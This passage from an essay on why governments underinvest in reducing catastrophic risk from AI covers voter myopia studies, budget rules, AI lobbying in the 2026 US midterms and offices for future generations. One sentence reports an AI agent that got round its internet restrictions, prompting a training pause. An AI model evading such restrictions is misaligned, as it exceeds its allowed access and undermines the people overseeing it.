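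They argue that these differences matter less than they seem to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already fund the best measures and further spending would achieve little. If returns fall as steeply as they expect, a government that ignored future people would still get most of the available reduction in risk. On Jones's curve, such a government would miss most of that reduction, because the first billions barely change the risk and only enormous sums cut it much. Nobody has the data to tell which is right, so nobody knows how much safety a government would lose by leaving future people out.

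A permanent loss of control would be easier to appraise than extinction in one respect, because later generations would exist and officials could count the harm to them under the existing rules. But that harm would be harder to value, because no agency has set a monetary value on living under a system that nobody can vote out or switch off. If incomes kept rising, an analysis that measured only deaths and output might even show a gain.

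## Elections, budgets and bodies that represent future people

The largest part of Shulman and Thornley's package was a plan that President Biden sent to Congress in the spring of 2022, as the US death toll from COVID-19 reached one million. He asked for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never approved it. By Shulman and Thornley's estimates, the plan would have been worth the money for people alive today, so neither a high discount rate nor neglect of future people is enough to explain why it failed.

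### Costs now, benefits that voters can't see

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion at the start and brings benefits evenly over the next ten years. A president who cares only about the four years before the next election ignores 60% of the benefits, and so would consider the programme worthwhile only if its total benefits were at least $25 billion, or 2.5 times its cost.

A politician also needs voters to notice the benefit, but when a programme against catastrophe succeeds, nothing happens. The $10 billion AI safety programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 136,000. If 136,000 countries each adopted a programme that effective, on average only one of them would avoid a catastrophe because of it, and that country wouldn't know the programme had worked.

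The millennium bug shows how voters can react to a disaster that doesn't happen. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Engineers replied that the repairs had worked. Some countries that had done much less also came through fairly well, which is partly why the argument continues.

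Future people can't vote, donate or protest. Children can't vote either, but their parents can, and nobody alive has a parent's stake in someone born in 2200.

Budget rules make long-term spending even harder. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, normally looks ten years ahead and counts only effects on the federal budget. Its estimate for an AI safety bill would include the grants but not the lives they might save. Congress also sets most research budgets one year at a time, so a ten-year programme needs its funding renewed in ten rounds of bargaining, with five congressional elections over that period.

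Congress has sometimes committed money for longer. In 2004, less than three years after someone posted anthrax to senators and journalists, it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Later Congresses moved some of the money to other health programmes.

A minister who approves a ten-year research programme will almost never be in the job when the results arrive. The British department responsible for AI, created in February 2023, had three secretaries of state in its first three years, not counting a minister who covered a maternity leave.

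### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. It tested whether the president's party did better where either kind had risen, after allowing for fixed differences between counties and for national swings.

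Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Politicians responded to these incentives, and between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

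That was probably a costly choice. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage during the next four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. These are averages, and additional spending would probably have returned less, but even a third of that return would have made it a good investment.

Voters' impatience doesn't explain well why disaster preparedness spending wins no votes. About 45% of the money went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and these won no votes either. The kind of benefit seems to matter more. Healy and Malhotra found that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on shared goods, such as clearing debris, did not. AI safety research doesn't pay individuals directly, so on this evidence it would win no votes even if it worked within a year.

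The study can't show what voters knew about preparedness spending, which came to between 53 cents and $1.59 a person over the three years before each election, excluding grants to fire departments. Few people would notice an increase in such a small amount. Researchers who ask people directly get a different answer. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, legislators typically think the public prefers help after a disaster and underestimate its support for preparing. Both findings could hold if voters like preparedness when they are told about it but usually aren't told.

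Politicians' beliefs about voters may matter as much to long-term policymaking as the voters themselves. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 elected politicians over several years and asked them to choose between short-term and long-term policies. Their choices depended on the short-term cost and on how far-sighted they thought their voters were. How close they were to an election had no detectable effect.

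### Impatience or distrust

In a 2008 experiment described in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested why voters might resist paying now for later benefits. They showed Americans a plan to repair the finances of Social Security, the public pension system, by raising taxes and trimming benefits a little now to avoid bigger tax rises and cuts later. Some people read that the crisis would come in five years without reform, and others that it would come in 40. Support for the plan was nearly 20 percent higher when the crisis was five years away.

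To find the reason, Jacobs and Matthews told some respondents that the reform was simple bookkeeping, and the gap shrank. It disappeared among people who trusted the government, so the delay mattered only to those who doubted that politicians would keep the money for its purpose. The study found little sign that people cared less about the future itself or worried that they would die before the benefits came.

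The experiment was a weaker test of distant benefits than it looks, because many participants didn't believe the date they were given. An early draft of the study, *Does Timing Matter?*, reports that the median participant who was told the crisis was 40 years away later estimated that it was about 20 years away. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about benefits a century away.

Other results fit the distrust explanation less well. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami 2024), a review of 57 studies, describes a Finnish experiment in which people accepted policies whose benefits would come in five to ten years. Support fell sharply when the wait was 20 to 30 years, and trust in politicians made no difference. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* found that a careful measure of personal patience predicted support for a delayed local investment but not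 for more complicated policies. Distrust probably explains most of Americans' reluctance to support policies whose benefits are a decade or two away, but the evidence on longer waits conflicts.

A second set of experiments tested what would reassure people. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, asked representative samples of Americans about a higher petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than if Congress would. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. In experiments on other public goods, a legally separate trust fund also raised support, but giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little.

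Based on these results, a government could try to win public support for AI safety spending by putting the money in a dedicated fund and giving the work to a technical agency that people already trust. But distrust of an AI programme would still be partly reasonable, because experts can't say how much risk a given research grant removes, whereas people can see whether a road has been repaired. A dedicated fund guarantees that officials spend the money on AI safety, but not that the spending reduces risk.

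### When governments do invest for the long term

Governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades away, and pension reform is the standard example. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Alan Jacobs studied pension reform in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and found three obstacles. Voters may punish the government for the cost, the benefits may be too hard to predict, and organised groups may prefer to push the cost onto one another instead of sharing it. Jonathan Boston, a policy scholar who finds the argument persuasive, restates it as three conditions for success: politicians who feel safe in their seats, large expected returns, and institutions that can get agreement from the groups who would pay.

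As Ogami summarises Jacobs, an interest group accepts a costly reform when its members gain in the long run and rival groups are strong enough to stop it from shifting the cost to them. An AI company racing its competitors is in a similar position. If it slows down alone, it loses customers, so it has a reason to support a slowdown only if its competitors must slow down too.

Elections have less effect on long-term policy than is commonly assumed. Ogami's review includes a study of 125 countries in which ruling parties passed fewer environmental laws in the year before an election. But members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental bills as an election approached, including members who took a lot of money from oil and gas companies. Safe seats generally make long-term policy easier, as do arrangements that give the opposition a share of power, because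 a party that expects to keep some influence has less reason to fear that its successors will cancel its plans.

Finnegan's *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds that rich democracies invest more in tackling climate change when they have proportional elections and when the government bargains regularly with industry. Proportional elections make politicians' seats safer, and bargaining lets the government compensate those who lose out. Germany did this when it agreed to end coal power by 2038 and paid the affected regions and companies. The United States has neither arrangement. The study compares a small number of countries that differ in many other ways, so it can't prove that these institutions cause the investment.

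Governments that cut their deficits tend to cut infrastructure and research, which would include AI safety research. Education and childcare hold up better because parents quickly notice cuts to them. Europeans who favour more spending on education turn against it when researchers tell them that pensions or unemployment benefits would be cut to pay for it. A programme that costs each American $3 a year can avoid a dispute over such cuts, but one that costs 1% of GDP, the minimum Charles Jones proposes, could not.

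Uncertainty may encourage politicians to invest for the long term. In a model by Bonfiglioli and Gancia, voters can't see what a politician does, so they judge her by results. She can look more able by skimping on investments whose benefits come later. When results depend more on luck, voters learn less about her ability from them, so she gains less by skimping. If the model is right, the economic upheaval many people expect from AI would make governments slightly less short-sighted, but nobody has tested this for AI.

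### AI in the 2026 midterms

Elected officials usually have little reason to prevent harms that are far off, as with pensions and climate change. Under the earliest forecasts of advanced AI, harm could come before the next presidential election, so this would matter much less. But the harm could still be unlikely within one term. A 1% risk of an AI catastrophe over a decade is about 0.4% over a four-year term, and a 10% risk is about 4%. Even at the higher risk, a president who ignores the danger has about a 96% chance of getting through the term without a catastrophe, and voters could not punish him for one that killed everyone.

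Lobbying is the other difference. People who will be retired in 2060 have no lobby, but the companies that would pay for AI rules now are among the richest in the world. Those companies are also divided, as they showed in 2026.

There were several warnings about AI that year. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its top models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace mattered. But at the end of September, President Trump said that the United States would not slow down. On the day he signed the White House accord with the companies, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

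His stated wish not to hold back American companies, and the race with China, explain his position better than the electoral calendar does. He wasn't protecting his own re-election, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. On the theory of electoral safety, that should have made him freer than most presidents to accept costs now. His party did face midterm elections in five weeks, but voters were by then wary of AI, so a purely electoral calculation might have favoured more caution.

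Two networks of political committees spent heavily on those elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A company can benefit from rules that cost its rivals more, and Ogami cites American companies that lobbied for climate rules for that reason. An AI company that backs regulation may have the same motive, though that doesn't show that the regulation is bad.

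The table's results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). When the article reported them that week, two of the races that Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
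| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The two networks together spent at least $117 million, more than Shulman and Thornley's probably outdated estimate of the world's yearly spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Win counts are weak evidence of either side's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

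Bores is a clearer case. He wrote New York's AI safety law and then lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, although the committees on his side outspent opposing committees by almost two to one. Other politicians could take his loss as a warning about writing such laws. However, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested over the Bores race. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, both won seats in the House.

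By November, opposition to AI had become a way to win votes. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would harm society more than help it, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly before most of the general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. One exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who had more than $4 million in support from the side that opposes regulation but lost in one of the year's biggest surprises.

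Candidates talked mostly about data centres, jobs and the power of billionaires rather than extinction, and HR NEWS notes that voters still don't rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires warn about extinction while building bunkers. Ben McAdams, a Democrat elected in Utah with help from Leading the Future, said AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Neither appealed to the interests of people who might never be born.

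A new federal law is still unlikely soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them, so a lobby that opposes a law only has to block it at one stage. Democrats now control the House, and some plan to hold hearings and demand documents from companies. This takes little effort and produces news, which may matter more than it seems. In an experiment Ogami describes, American local politicians who had faced an opponent at their last election became more willing to raise fees for repairs after reading about news coverage of infrastructure failures. Incident reports under the state AI laws could have a similar effect, because they let voters and politicians read about near misses.

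### Offices for future generations

Because future people cannot vote, some governments have created offices to defend their interests. Most of these offices can only advise, and the two that could do more did not last in that form.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could ask government bodies for information and was entitled to reasonable time to prepare opinions on bills, which in effect let him delay them. Members of parliament came to resent the interference and the cost. They did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006 and later abolished the commission.

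Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints about the environment and in some cases order an activity to stop. When Viktor Orbán's government reorganised the ombudsmen under a new constitution in 2012, it made the commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman, with a smaller staff and mostly advisory powers. Two cases don't prove that strong offices fail, but an office that can delay a government is vulnerable because it makes enemies in every parliament and the future people it protects can't vote to save it.

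Wales chose a weaker office that has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to advise them and review their work. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations must publish its reasons. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a planned motorway around Newport that a public inquiry had supported and that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, had opposed the road, but her influence is hard to measure because Drakeford gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons. The courts have given the Act little force. Also in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure and treated its duties as broad aspirations.

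The current Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, has a strategy to 2030 with five missions, covering putting the Act into practice, climate and nature, health, culture and language, and the economy. AI is not one of them. He can advise a Welsh hospital on how it uses AI, but the British government and Parliament in London hold most of the powers needed to regulate the companies that build it.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, with 17 members from all the main parties. Each government has to send parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares the reply. It also studies new technologies, and in 2021 it questioned a system based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model as it would an expert witness. Because the committee includes both government and opposition members, it may help long-term plans survive a change of government, which is the advantage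 Ogami finds in power-sharing. The committee doesn't normally handle bills or the budget, so it can educate members but can't fund anything.

International bodies have even less power. In 2028, world leaders will review progress on the UN's non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. Separately, in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss them. Neither covers military uses or has a mandate to represent future people. In December 2024, Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner with "intergenerational fairness" in his title, and Ursula von der Leyen asked him to write a strategy on it. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport, while another commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is mainly responsible for the AI Act.

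The philosopher Tyler John has studied reforms that would bring governments' incentives closer to the interests of future generations. In 2021 he and fellow philosopher William MacAskill suggested citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot, that would advise on behalf of future people, and in the longer run a chamber of parliament devoted to them. The members would not face election. In the petrol tax experiments, however, taking budget decisions away from elected politicians did little to increase people's willingness to pay.

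None of these offices would have helped Biden's pandemic plan much, because most of the people it would have protected were already alive and could vote. A fund that Congress couldn't easily divert to other uses would have reduced some of the distrust, and a ten-year appropriation like the one of 2004 would have avoided some of the yearly bargaining. Both measures would suit a $10 billion programme for AI safety just as well, and neither requires anyone to decide how much future people are worth. But Congress would still have to vote for the money once, and in 2004 it did so when its members still had the anthrax attacks in mind.
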